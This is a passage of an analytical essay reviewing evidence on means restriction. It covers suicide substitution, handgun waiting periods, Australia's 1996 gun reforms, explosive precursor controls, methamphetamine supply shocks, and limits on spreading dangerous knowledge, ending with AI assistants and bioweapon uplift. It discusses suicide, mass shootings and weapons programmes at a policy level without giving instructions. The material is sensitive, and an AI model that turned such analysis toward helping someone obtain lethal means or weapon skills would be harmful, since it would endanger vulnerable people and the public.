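The interviews included only people who survived, which is a more serious limitation than faulty memory. A restriction most needs to save people who would otherwise have died, and they may have been more determined than the survivors. In the Austrian study, patients whose crises had lasted longer than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent. Most of the patients had used medicines in their attempt, so the results may not apply to people who choose more lethal methods. Two-thirds had attempted suicide before, and for them the ten-minute crisis was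 part of a much longer illness or period of distress.

### What happens to people who are stopped or survive?

Many people who are stopped from attempting suicide do not later die by suicide using another method. In 1978 the American researcher Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from jumping from a well-known bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

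This comes closer than any interview to testing the effect of a restriction, because something stopped these people when they were about to act. But unlike a fence, a police officer can talk to the person and take them to hospital, and people who hesitate long enough to be stopped may be more ambivalent than those who don't. A follow-up can also miss deaths among people who have moved away.

Later research on survivors supports the same conclusion. *Attempters' Longterm Survival*, by Harvard's Means Matter, summarises a 2002 review of 90 studies of people who had received medical care after a suicide attempt. About 7% later died by suicide, 23% made another attempt and survived, and 70% made no further attempt. The studies followed people for different lengths of time and would have missed some later suicides.

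*Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed 98 people for 37 years after they attempted suicide in 1963. Thirteen of them (13%) died by suicide, including seven of the 27 men (26%), although these numbers are small.

These studies leave out everyone who died at the first attempt, and everyone in them received some medical care. They may therefore understate the later risk for people saved by a restriction, who may have been more determined and may never see a doctor. But the underestimate would have to be enormous for most of those saved to eventually die by suicide.

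### Are deaths prevented or postponed?

Someone who doesn't switch today may still attempt suicide next year. Suppose a restriction delays every death it affects by three years. Total deaths would be lower for three years, then return to their old level as the postponed deaths occurred. If the total stays low for much longer than that, either the restriction has prevented deaths or something else has reduced them. In Switzerland, the fall in suicides after the army reform was not followed by a compensating rise in the following years. This is evidence against short delays, but some deaths may have been delayed for much longer.

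Later suicides can be added to the formula. If a share q of the people whom a restriction saves eventually die by suicide,

share of deaths lastingly averted = r × (1 − s × k) × (1 − q)

In the earlier example, the restriction saved 36 people. If 13% of them later die by suicide, about 31 are saved for good, and the other five gain some years of life. If q were 50%, 18 would still be saved for good.

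Economists have made very different assumptions about switching. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* (Ryen and Vimefall, 2025) reviewed 16 evaluations, four of them on means restriction. A study of pesticide bans in 14 countries assumed a little switching, and a study of Australian barriers assumed none because a meta-analysis had found no effect on suicides at nearby locations. A study of an American bridge barrier assumed that everyone it stopped would try another method. The fourth study calculated how many deaths its programme would have to prevent to be worth the cost, without estimating the programme's effect.

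The American study assumed that everyone would switch (s = 1) and that 12–13% of those who survived would die by suicide later. It still found the barrier highly cost-effective, at about $180,000 per life saved, and all of the benefit came from the lower lethality of the other methods. Because the study assumed switching, it is not evidence that people switch. But it shows that a restriction can be worthwhile even if everyone does, provided that k is low enough.

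The time horizon also matters, and it ranged from one year to 100 years across the 16 evaluations. The pesticide study assumed that the bans would stay fully effective for almost the whole century. A short horizon can miss deaths that were only postponed, while using a long one means assuming that no new and equally lethal method becomes common.

### When is substitution low?

The evidence on suicide suggests five conditions under which a restriction on any means of harm should lose little of its effect to substitution.

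1. The intention to act usually fades before the person could obtain and prepare another means. This depends on how long the intention lasts compared with the delay.
2. The person has settled on one means, or knows of few others. Publicity about alternatives weakens this condition.
3. The restriction covers close substitutes as well. *Methods of Suicide Used by People With Cancer* suggests that people may switch more readily between similar methods than between very different ones, so a ban on one product is weaker if a near-equivalent stays on sale.
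4. Switching takes real effort, and nobody else supplies the missing materials, skill or encouragement.
5. Alternatives are not becoming easier to get for other reasons, as toxic medicines and cars were when domestic gas became safer.

These conditions don't have to hold perfectly, because substitution does less damage when the alternatives are less harmful. But the first, second and fourth conditions do not hold for someone who has planned for months, knows several methods and is willing to make the effort. For such a person, s is close to 1, and a restriction reduces harm only if no comparably destructive method remains within reach.

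## Does restriction also work against people who want to harm others?

A suicidal crisis may last minutes or hours, but the FBI's study of active shooters found that planned attacks usually take at least a week to prepare. A delay that outlasts a suicidal crisis barely inconveniences someone who plans for that long, and they also have time to look for a way around it.

Many killings are not planned like this. Someone who shoots a neighbour during an argument may be closer in state of mind to a person in a suicidal crisis than to a terrorist. Researchers know far more about ordinary homicide because it is common enough for the effect of a new law to show up in yearly figures. The evidence is therefore strongest for the violence that most resembles suicide and weakest for planned attacks.

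### Guns and impulsive violence

Many American states have at some time required a wait, typically of two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. It used a difference-in-differences design, with the other states as the comparison, and adjusted for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption, the age of the population and other influences.

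Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state, and this result held up in models that allowed each state its own long-term trend. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, but that result did not hold up in the same models. The weaker evidence for suicide than for homicide is surprising if restriction works mainly because suicidal crises are short.

States may pass such laws when crime is changing for other reasons. Luca and colleagues reduced this problem by studying the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998 on 19 states that would not otherwise have had one. They again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that few people switched to other methods.

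The result is open to dispute. Luca and colleagues could not adjust for changes in policing or drug use, both of which may have affected homicide in the 1990s. Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook's earlier study of the Brady Act found no overall effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently and argue that their classification is more accurate. They may be right, but it is worrying that the finding depends so much on how researchers classify the states. After the new study appeared, Cook rated the science at "a B or B-plus", according to Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*.

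*The Science of Gun Policy*, by the research organisation RAND, is the most thorough review of American gun laws. Its fifth and final edition, published in January (RAND, 2026), covers 207 studies and 18 types of law, and grades the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides but only limited evidence that they reduce firearm homicides. The grades reflect how many good studies point the same way, not how large the effect is. The higher grade for total homicides therefore does not imply that waiting periods for guns prevent killings by other means, which they are unlikely to do.

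If the 17% estimate is roughly right, anger, like a suicidal crisis, often passes before the person can get a gun. A waiting period does not delay someone who already owns a gun, or someone who has been planning for a month and orders one a week earlier.

Court orders can restrict one person's access to guns instead of everyone's. According to Napoletano, RAND finds moderate evidence that banning people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns reduces killings of intimate partners, both with guns and overall. The evidence is stronger where the law also makes people hand over the guns they already have.

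The fall in total killings makes this some of the most relevant evidence on guns. An abusive partner may stay dangerous for months or years, knows where to find the victim and usually has other weapons within reach. If total killings still fall, restriction can do some good even when the wish to harm lasts. But part of the effect may come from deterrence, because a person who breaks the order risks arrest.

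"Red-flag" laws go further and let a court remove guns from anyone it judges dangerous. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) listed the evidence on these laws as inconclusive. By 2026, according to Napoletano, RAND had found limited evidence that they reduce suicides, but its grades include no comparable finding for mass shootings.

In 2019, Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 Californian cases in which someone had sought an order because a person seemed likely to carry out a mass shooting. None of those people had carried one out by the time the researchers checked. But most people who make such threats never act on them, and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many shootings the orders prevented. The orders work only if someone notices the danger and reports it, which is realistic in many cases because nearly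 half of American mass shooters reveal their plans beforehand.

### Guns and mass shootings

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within 12 days, the government had banned semi-automatic weapons, organised a buyback and introduced licensing, according to Reuters' *Beachside shooting throws Australia's gun control regime into question* (2025). Australians handed in about 650,000 newly banned guns through the buyback. Owners had to register their guns and lock them away, and could no longer give self-defence as a reason for having one.

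The University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018) describes the best-known evaluation. In the 18 years through 1996, Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five victims, and in the next 22 years it had none. Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and colleagues estimated the odds of such a gap arising by chance at one in 200,000.

That calculation treats the 1979–1996 rate as normal. The Australian researcher Samara McPhedran disputes this and argues that the long gap may be a return to the lower rate before 1987. Eleven of the 13 shootings happened between 1987 and 1996, and only two in the previous eight years. At that earlier rate of one every four years, the chance of 22 years without a mass shooting would still be only 0.4%. At one every eight years, it would be about 6%. Two events are too few to establish the rate, so McPhedran's explanation is possible,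 but it requires mass shootings to have been naturally very rare.

The comparison with New Zealand presents problems for both sides. New Zealand kept semi-automatic rifles legal, yet it too had no shooting on this scale from 1997 until 2019, when a licensed gun owner killed 51 people in Christchurch. But it has about a fifth of Australia's population, so it would have had longer gaps between such shootings anyway. RNZ's *Australia has learned valuable lessons from its own shooting tragedies* attributes the attack to New Zealand's weaker laws and cites an estimate that Australia's reforms averted 16 mass shootings. That is the number Australia would have had over 22 years at its old rate (13 ÷ 18 × 22), so the estimate depends on the old rate continuing without the reforms, which is the point in dispute.

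The emergency doctor Caillin Langmann (2025) makes a different objection in *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”*. In six of the 13 cases, the attacker killed people two or three at a time, which was possible with almost any gun. In five of the other seven, the gun was of a type that the reforms did not ban. Langmann concludes that these five attacks would have happened anyway. That conclusion is too strong, because the reforms also changed who could get a gun and how owners had to store it. But the evidence weakens the case that banning rapid-fire weapons, on its own, ended the shootings.

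The gap did not last. Langmann counts four more mass shootings after the evaluations appeared, and in December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They used legally obtained guns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reports that the state has since limited most owners to four guns. It began buying back the surplus in November 2026. The Bondi attack shows that a licensing system restricts only the people whom officials recognise as dangerous, but one attack can't show that the 1996 reforms failed to prevent others.

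Mass killings by other means also continued after 1996. Arsonists killed 15 people in 2000 and 11 in 2011, a driver killed six in 2017, and a man with a knife killed six in 2024. Nobody knows whether any of these attackers would have used a gun under the old laws, but an evaluation that counts only shootings would classify all four years as successes.

Evidence on Australian homicide as a whole is weak. Gun homicides were falling by about 3% a year before the reforms and by 7.5% a year afterwards, but the numbers were small enough that the difference could be chance. Homicides by other means also began to fall, which is evidence against substitution but suggests that something besides gun laws was reducing violence. By Langmann's count, seven of eight studies found no link between the reforms and gun homicide. One of these, Gilmour and colleagues' *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms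 Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018), used a difference-in-differences design to account for other changes. Baker and McPhedran's earlier *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* compared deaths with forecasts and found that only gun suicide departed from its expected trend.

In *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders find that the strongest evidence is consistent with the reforms having reduced gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but they note that such deaths were already declining before 1996. A fair reading is that the reforms probably prevented some mass shootings, though nobody can say how many, and that any effect on total homicide was too small to separate from the trend.

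Evidence from Canada is less encouraging. Langmann's *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* covers 1974 to 2020, when governments introduced licensing, waiting periods, limits on magazine size and bans on several types of gun. Mass homicide declined gradually throughout, with no clear change after most of these laws. After the controls of the 1980s, mass homicide by gun rose compared with mass homicide by other methods.

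Some restrictions aim to make an attack less deadly rather than prevent it. For example, limits on how many rounds a gun's magazine can hold mean that a shooter has to reload more often. Andrew Morral of RAND told CBS News that such a limit would seem to reduce the number of bullets someone can fire in a short time. This could work even against a fully determined attacker, because it reduces the harm they can do without relying on discouraging them from trying.

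Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway (2019) studied 69 American shootings from 1990 to 2017 in which at least six victims died. Attacks with large magazines killed 62% more people on average, and states that didn't ban these magazines had more than twice the rate of high-fatality shootings. Part of the difference in deaths may reflect intent, since someone who wants to kill more people may choose a larger magazine. States with bans also tend to have other strict gun laws, which may explain part of the difference in rates.

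In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), RAND raised its rating of the evidence for an effect of magazine bans on mass shootings to "limited", and it kept that rating in the 2026 edition. *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, stresses that RAND found the evidence on violent crime "inconclusive". It reports the finding accurately, but inconclusive evidence does not show that there is no effect. The gun-control group Everytown cites an estimate that the federal ban on assault weapons and large magazines could have prevented 38 public mass shootings between 2005 and 2022 if it had not expired. The estimate projects a trend, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the trend would have continued.

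Rare events make all such estimates fragile. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* points out that mass shootings are rare and that researchers have only 50 states to compare. If a law cut attacks from an average of six a year to four, researchers would need about 20 years of data from before the law and another 20 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The evidence for a restriction that prevents a third of attacks could therefore be rated inconclusive for decades.

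People who expect a ban can also stock up before it takes effect. In 2020, RAND found limited evidence that sales and prices of assault weapons and large magazines rise before bans. The buyers are mostly ordinary owners, but the weapons can remain in circulation for many years.

### Explosives and what attackers use instead

Explosives are a closer parallel to the worry about AI giving people dangerous skills, because someone who can't buy a bomb has to know how to make one. Governments have tried to restrict precursors, the chemicals needed to make bombs. Many precursors have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning or cosmetics, so a complete ban is rarely practical.

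The European Union's first rules on explosives precursors applied from 2014, and a stricter regulation replaced them in 2021. Members of the public can't buy the most dangerous precursors above certain concentrations unless their country issues licences and they have one. The rules combine this restriction with surveillance by requiring shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours.

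The United States has no equivalent federal system for sales to the public. A 2007 law required the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of one common precursor. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but had not completed it more than a decade later. A separate security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

Nobody has evaluated controls on explosive precursors the way researchers have evaluated pesticide bans. The European Commission reported in 2017 that fewer precursors were on sale and that police were better able to investigate suspicious incidents, but neither finding measures the number of attacks. The US National Academies compared several kinds of control in 2018, but lacked the data for a full analysis of costs and benefits. Bombers still made their own explosives for the attacks in Brussels in 2016 and Manchester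 in 2017, which killed 32 and 22 people. These attacks show that the European controls did not stop everyone, but we don't know how many other would-be bombers gave up or failed.

Buying materials can expose a plot. In 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas. The FBI found that he was planning a bombing, apparently alone, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. He might have failed anyway, but because he couldn't make the chemical himself, he had to order it from a stranger who had reason to question the purchase.

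Many lone attackers in Europe since the mid-2010s have used vehicles or blades. Precursor controls may have contributed to this, but so may terrorist propaganda, which encouraged simple attacks, and police pressure on organised networks, which left more people acting without trained help. Because these changes overlapped, the shift to simpler weapons is weak evidence about the effect of the controls.

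Attacks with simpler weapons usually kill fewer people. On the same day in December 2012, a man with a blade wounded 24 people at a Chinese primary school and killed none, while a gunman killed 26 at an American one. But a simple weapon can occasionally be as deadly as a bomb. A driver in Nice killed 86 people in 2016, more than the Brussels and Manchester bombers combined. An attacker who switches from explosives to a vehicle may therefore be less dangerous on average, but can still kill many people.

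Nearly all determined attackers will switch to another method, so s in the substitution formula, r × (1 − s × k), is close to 1. The harm averted then depends on the share of attempts blocked (r) and the relative harm of the alternative (k). This comparison uses the expected harm of each option, including the chance that the attempt fails.

Suppose a would-be bomber has a 50% chance of killing 20 people, for an expected toll of ten deaths. If the same person would have a 90% chance of killing three people with a vehicle, the expected toll of that attack is 2.7 deaths, and k is 0.27 (2.7/10). A restriction that blocks 80% of such bombings would avert 58% of the expected deaths even if everyone it blocked switched to a vehicle.

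If the bomber is a novice with only a 10% chance of success, the bombing's expected toll is two deaths. Then k is 1.35, and the restriction increases expected deaths because it pushes an incompetent bomber towards a simpler method. These figures are illustrative, but an attacker who would probably fail with a sophisticated weapon may do less harm if they spend months on it, during which the police might find them, than if they switch to an easy one.

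### Offenders who adapt

The classic study of adaptation, *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. It modelled the different types of attack together to test whether a fall in one went with a rise in another. After American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell, but other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Similarly, stronger defences at embassies led to fewer sieges there but more assassinations.

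This is good evidence that terrorists substitute one kind of attack for another, but it does not show whether the detectors reduced total harm, because counting incidents treats all attacks as equal. Hijackers often held a hundred or more hostages and released most of them unhurt, whereas kidnappers usually take one person or a few, and assassins kill. The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to act against hijackers, so the detectors may not have caused all of the fall in hijackings.

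Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated hijackers by motive in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, which covered 1,101 attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003. Measures such as metal detectors significantly reduced attempts by people who wanted money, an escape route or a flight to Cuba, but not attempts by terrorists. The terrorist sample was smaller, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the pattern fits the worry that restriction stops less committed offenders first.

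Drug markets are a harder test, because suppliers profit from getting around each control. In 1995 the American government shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects in California. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

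Although this was one of the largest supply shocks in the history of American drug enforcement, the price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially even while the drug was scarce.

American states and the federal government later restricted shop sales of the medicines that small laboratories used to make the drug. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) estimated that these rules reduced the number of laboratories by 36%, with most of the effect on small ones. They found no change in the drug's price, purity or consumption. Larger producers, many of them abroad, evidently met the demand.

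How far this applies to a dangerous capability depends on whether people can buy it. Drug users who can't make a drug can buy it from someone who can, but a lone attacker who can't make an explosive usually has no supplier, and asking around for one may lead to an informer. If the attacker found a supplier, restrictions on making the weapon would matter much less.

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting, cameras and street barriers to make an offence harder or riskier without trying to reform the offender. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement, defined broadly to include changes of target, method and type of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks.

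In 27% of the checks, crime also fell among targets that the measure did not protect. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. A likely explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where a measure begins and ends, so some avoid the whole area. Where crime did move to nearby places, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction at the protected targets.

These percentages are shares of the checks made for displacement, so they don't mean that 26% of prevented offences happened elsewhere. Researchers can also find displacement only where they look, and most look at the surrounding streets, so they would probably miss a burglar who took up fraud. Most of the evaluations concerned theft, burglary and similar crimes, whose offenders often choose whatever is easy. Someone with a grievance against a particular workplace, or whose cause requires a particular kind of victim,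 has stronger reasons to persist.

### Which mechanisms work on a determined attacker?

Means restriction prevents suicides in large part by delaying people until a crisis passes. This mostly doesn't apply to people who plan to harm others, though research on waiting periods suggests that it still matters for impulsive killings. Delaying a patient attacker by a week has little value unless someone intervenes during that week.

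Friction, the extra effort that a restriction demands, still works against people who want to harm others, but less well. Some people who begin to plan an attack are less determined than others and will give up if it takes longer. Righetti estimates that 32% persist after three months and 8% after a year, which implies that adding months to a project could stop many more people than adding days. These estimates are rough, and the people who persist are probably the most dangerous. The hijacking data also suggest that friction stops opportunists more reliably than terrorists.

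A lack of skill hinders individuals more than organisations. A group can recruit a chemist, divide the work and learn from its failures. The Irish Republican Army kept making bombs for more than two decades after the authorities in Northern Ireland began to restrict precursors. A lone actor has to solve every problem alone, and the fall in small drug laboratories suggests that restrictions stop amateurs more easily than professionals. But a lone actor's lack of skill no longer protects the public if someone else supplies the finished product or the missing skill.

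Less lethal alternatives reduce harm whatever the attacker's state of mind. If everyone who is blocked switches to the next best means, the share of harm averted is r × (1 − k), where r is the share of attackers blocked and k is the lethality of the next best means divided by that of the restricted one. A ban on one type of rifle may achieve little if the attacker can use a similar one, because k is close to 1. If the restricted means could kill 10,000 people and the best alternative would kill 20, k is 0.002, and the restriction would keep 99.8% of its benefit even if it dissuaded no one from attacking. The case for restricting the most destructive means is therefore stronger than the case for restricting ordinary weapons, provided that the restriction blocks access.

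Detection is the one mechanism that can work better on people who plan an attack than on people in a crisis. Nobody has time to respond to a person who acts within ten minutes, but someone who spends months trying to obtain a restricted material may alert a supplier each time they search, ask or buy. Detection depends on suppliers knowing what to look for and police acting on their reports. It also depends on the attacker still needing to obtain something restricted, which the gunmen at Bondi Beach did not, because they already had their guns legally.

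## Can knowledge be restricted in the way an object can?

A pesticide ban works partly because people use pesticides up. After the South Korean ban, old stocks seem to have run down over about three years. But people still have written instructions after using them or passing them on, and copying them for a million strangers costs almost nothing.

This makes small failures far more serious. Suppose 1,000 people each have something dangerous, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting a stranger have it. If it is a gun, about one stranger a year gets a gun. If it is a set of instructions and the stranger posts them online, one failure is enough to give them to everybody. The chance that a secret survives for t years is

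(1 − p)^(n × t)

where n is the number of people who know it and p is each person's annual chance of leaking it. With p at 0.1%, a secret that ten people know has a 90% chance of surviving ten years. If 1,000 people know it, the chance is about 0.005%.

A text does no harm until someone thinks of using it and has the skill to do so. Besides keeping information secret, governments and professions have tried to stop people from getting the idea or acquiring the skill.

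### How publicity spreads a method

Cognitive availability, which is how readily a method comes to mind and how feasible it seems, can change while the physical supply stays the same. In 1998 the media in Hong Kong widely reported a suicide by a new form of gas poisoning, and people in Taiwan could read the same reports. According to *The Impact of Media Reporting*, Taiwanese suicides by this method rose from 0.1 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 5.1 in 2010, when they made up more than 30% of all suicides. *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* points out that the means were also available in Western countries, where very few people died this way.

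In one set of interviews, 87% of Taiwanese survivors said media reports had contributed to their choice of method. The figure relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour, but evidence from Japan suggests that the publicity did more than redirect people who would have died anyway. A later study of Taiwanese attitudes to the method reports that its arrival in Japan raised the total suicide rate among people aged 25 to 44 by more than 10%, with no apparent fall in suicides by other methods.

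Publicity about familiar methods has a smaller effect. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) pooled the better studies of suicides after news reports. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). Grief might explain a general rise, but not why the celebrity's own method increased most. Ordinary reporting on suicide had no detectable effect. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies were more likely to be published if they found an effect.

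The best-known attempt to reduce such publicity concerned suicides on the Vienna subway. Newspapers had covered them dramatically, and suicides and attempts there had climbed steeply since 1984. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and urged journalists to report these deaths less or not at all. Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck found nine deaths and ten attempts in the first half of 1987, then two deaths and one attempt after the guidelines, as summarised in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013). The numbers stayed low until the study ended in 1996.

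The fall from 19 to three is striking, but the guidelines were introduced at the peak of an unusual cluster, which might have ended anyway. The numbers are also small, and there was no comparison subway. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* adds that an earlier analysis of the same system found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports.

A later analysis estimated that the guidelines prevented 81 suicides a year across Austria, with a 95% range of 13 to 149. The effect was concentrated where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This is better evidence than the subway figures, because a general improvement in mental health would probably not follow newspaper circulation. But even at the 1987 peak, the fall in subway suicides was equivalent to only about 14 deaths a year. Most of the 81 prevented suicides must therefore have been outside the subway,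 where it is harder to be sure that newspapers were the reason.

Other countries have not clearly repeated Austria's success. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, the share of stories that left out the method rose by about a third. But only three studies measured deaths, and their pooled result was a 3% fall, ranging from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Canada's guidelines, which some journalists opposed, did less well than Austria's.

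There is good evidence that publicity can spread a method, but weaker evidence that voluntarily limiting publicity saves lives. Such restraint also works only on people who would not have looked for the information themselves. *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, based on a large online survey, found that cognitive availability (how readily a method comes to mind) matters most when people are thinking about suicide, while physical access matters more when they attempt it.

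Something similar could happen with weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) warns that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed. That could happen even if the assistants gave each of them very little real help.

### What a text leaves out

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives a standard definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy without meeting each other. Tacit knowledge is knowledge they have not put into words and perhaps cannot. A recipe is explicit, for example, but knowing by touch when the dough is ready is tacit. People learn tacit knowledge by practice, usually beside someone who already has it.

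The history of weapons programmes suggests that tacit knowledge can be a serious obstacle even for governments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for making a bacterial weapon. Its staff could not produce the weapon until the scientists who designed it came to work beside them. They then needed three years of testing to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

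In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the same researcher describes another Soviet facility that recruited leading virologists and still spent about five years training them in weapons work. Former American weapons scientists estimated that their programme had needed about two decades. When she asked some of them whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, they at first thought it would be easy, but they changed their minds after going through the stages one at a time.

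Nuclear programmes have also had trouble building weapons from written designs. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recounts that the Soviet Union obtained American bomb documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the American project had taken. Pakistan reportedly received a Chinese bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, with little effect on its progress. In the United States, a second weapons laboratory had access to everything the first had written down, but its first two tests failed.

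None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry, which would have taken years no matter how skilled its scientists were. The second American laboratory was also trying out new designs and materials.

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of a terrorist group failing to make a biological weapon. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, yet never made one capable of mass casualties. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who studied the cult, thought that growing bacteria required a hands-on feel that its members lacked. But according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he considered chemical weapons more accessible, because trained people can get further with written instructions. The need for tacit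 knowledge therefore gives more protection against some kinds of weapon than others.

It is also unclear how far the experience of states applies to individuals. The Soviet and American programmes wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and deliver. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a lone actor would also need a wide range of skills, because a pathogen isn't a weapon until someone has processed it and found a way to spread it. This argument is convincing for an agent that harms only the people directly exposed to it, but less so for one that passes from person to person.

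Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time. Dennis gives the example of a technique for copying DNA, which at first depended on each laboratory having a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so a laboratory now needs only someone trained to use it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but will probably not stop it.

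### Attempts to keep knowledge secret

In 1946 the United States made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. In the 1960s an American laboratory ran an experiment to find out how much protection the secrecy still gave. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and how they succeeded on paper.

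Yet few states have built nuclear weapons. The secrecy probably slowed some countries down, and it was easier to enforce than most because officials could recognise the sensitive figures and designs. But the material has been the more durable barrier, because other governments can often detect the large facilities needed to enrich uranium. The most successful case of restricting dangerous knowledge has therefore depended largely on restricting an object.

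Cryptography had no such bottleneck. The United States classified it as a munition in 1954, making it a crime to export without approval. The controls worked reasonably well for about two decades, while few people outside governments and large companies needed strong encryption. In 1976 two academics published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a key, and by the early 1990s a programmer had put a free encryption program on the internet. Opponents of the controls printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code was protected speech, and in 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions on retail and open-source encryption software. By then, online commerce depended on encryption, so the controls were obstructing a great many legitimate users.

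Biologists have mostly relied on voluntary restraint. In 1974 a group of American researchers called for a pause in some kinds of genetic engineering, and the following year scientists agreed on safety rules. Soviet scientists continued such experiments during the pause, as part of a secret weapons programme. In January 2012 influenza researchers paused work that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year.

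Withholding the results of that work proved harder. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out key details. It reversed its position in March 2012, after the researchers revised their papers, and both papers appeared within months. The pauses gave scientists time to discuss safety, but they bound only those who agreed to take part.

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or keep information likely to be useful to someone preparing a terrorist attack, unless the person has a reasonable excuse such as journalism or academic research. A 2019 law extended the offence to viewing such material online. American law is narrower. It bans teaching people to make explosives if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans one.

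These laws do not remove attack manuals from the internet. Their main benefit is probably that they let British police arrest someone for having a manual before an attack takes place. It is very hard to tell how many attacks this prevents, because nobody knows which of the people convicted would have committed one.

### Delay and filtering

In most of these cases, restricting knowledge delayed its spread. The value of the delay depended on how people used it. A five-year delay is valuable if it allows scientists to develop a vaccine or suppliers to start screening their customers, but much less so if nobody prepares. A leak can also end the delay for everyone at once, whereas a banned product becomes available again one sale at a time.

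Restriction also filters people by ability, and it does least to stop the most capable. An expert can often reconstruct a missing step, but a novice may not even realise that one is missing. Withholding an explanation can also lengthen a project, and Righetti estimates that many plotters give up as the months pass.

### If the information is already public

One objection is that restricting AI is pointless because its answers are already on the internet. In January 2024 a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of biological weapons, because they offered no new information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quoted this conclusion and agreed that the models then available added little to what was already on the internet. It also pointed out that information is only part of what an attack requires.

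A novice rarely lacks access to information, but the relevant facts may be scattered across hundreds of specialist papers, some of them wrong or out of date. A novice needs someone to choose the right papers, explain them and work out why an attempt has failed. Such help is scarce because it has usually come from experts, who have limited time and may become suspicious.

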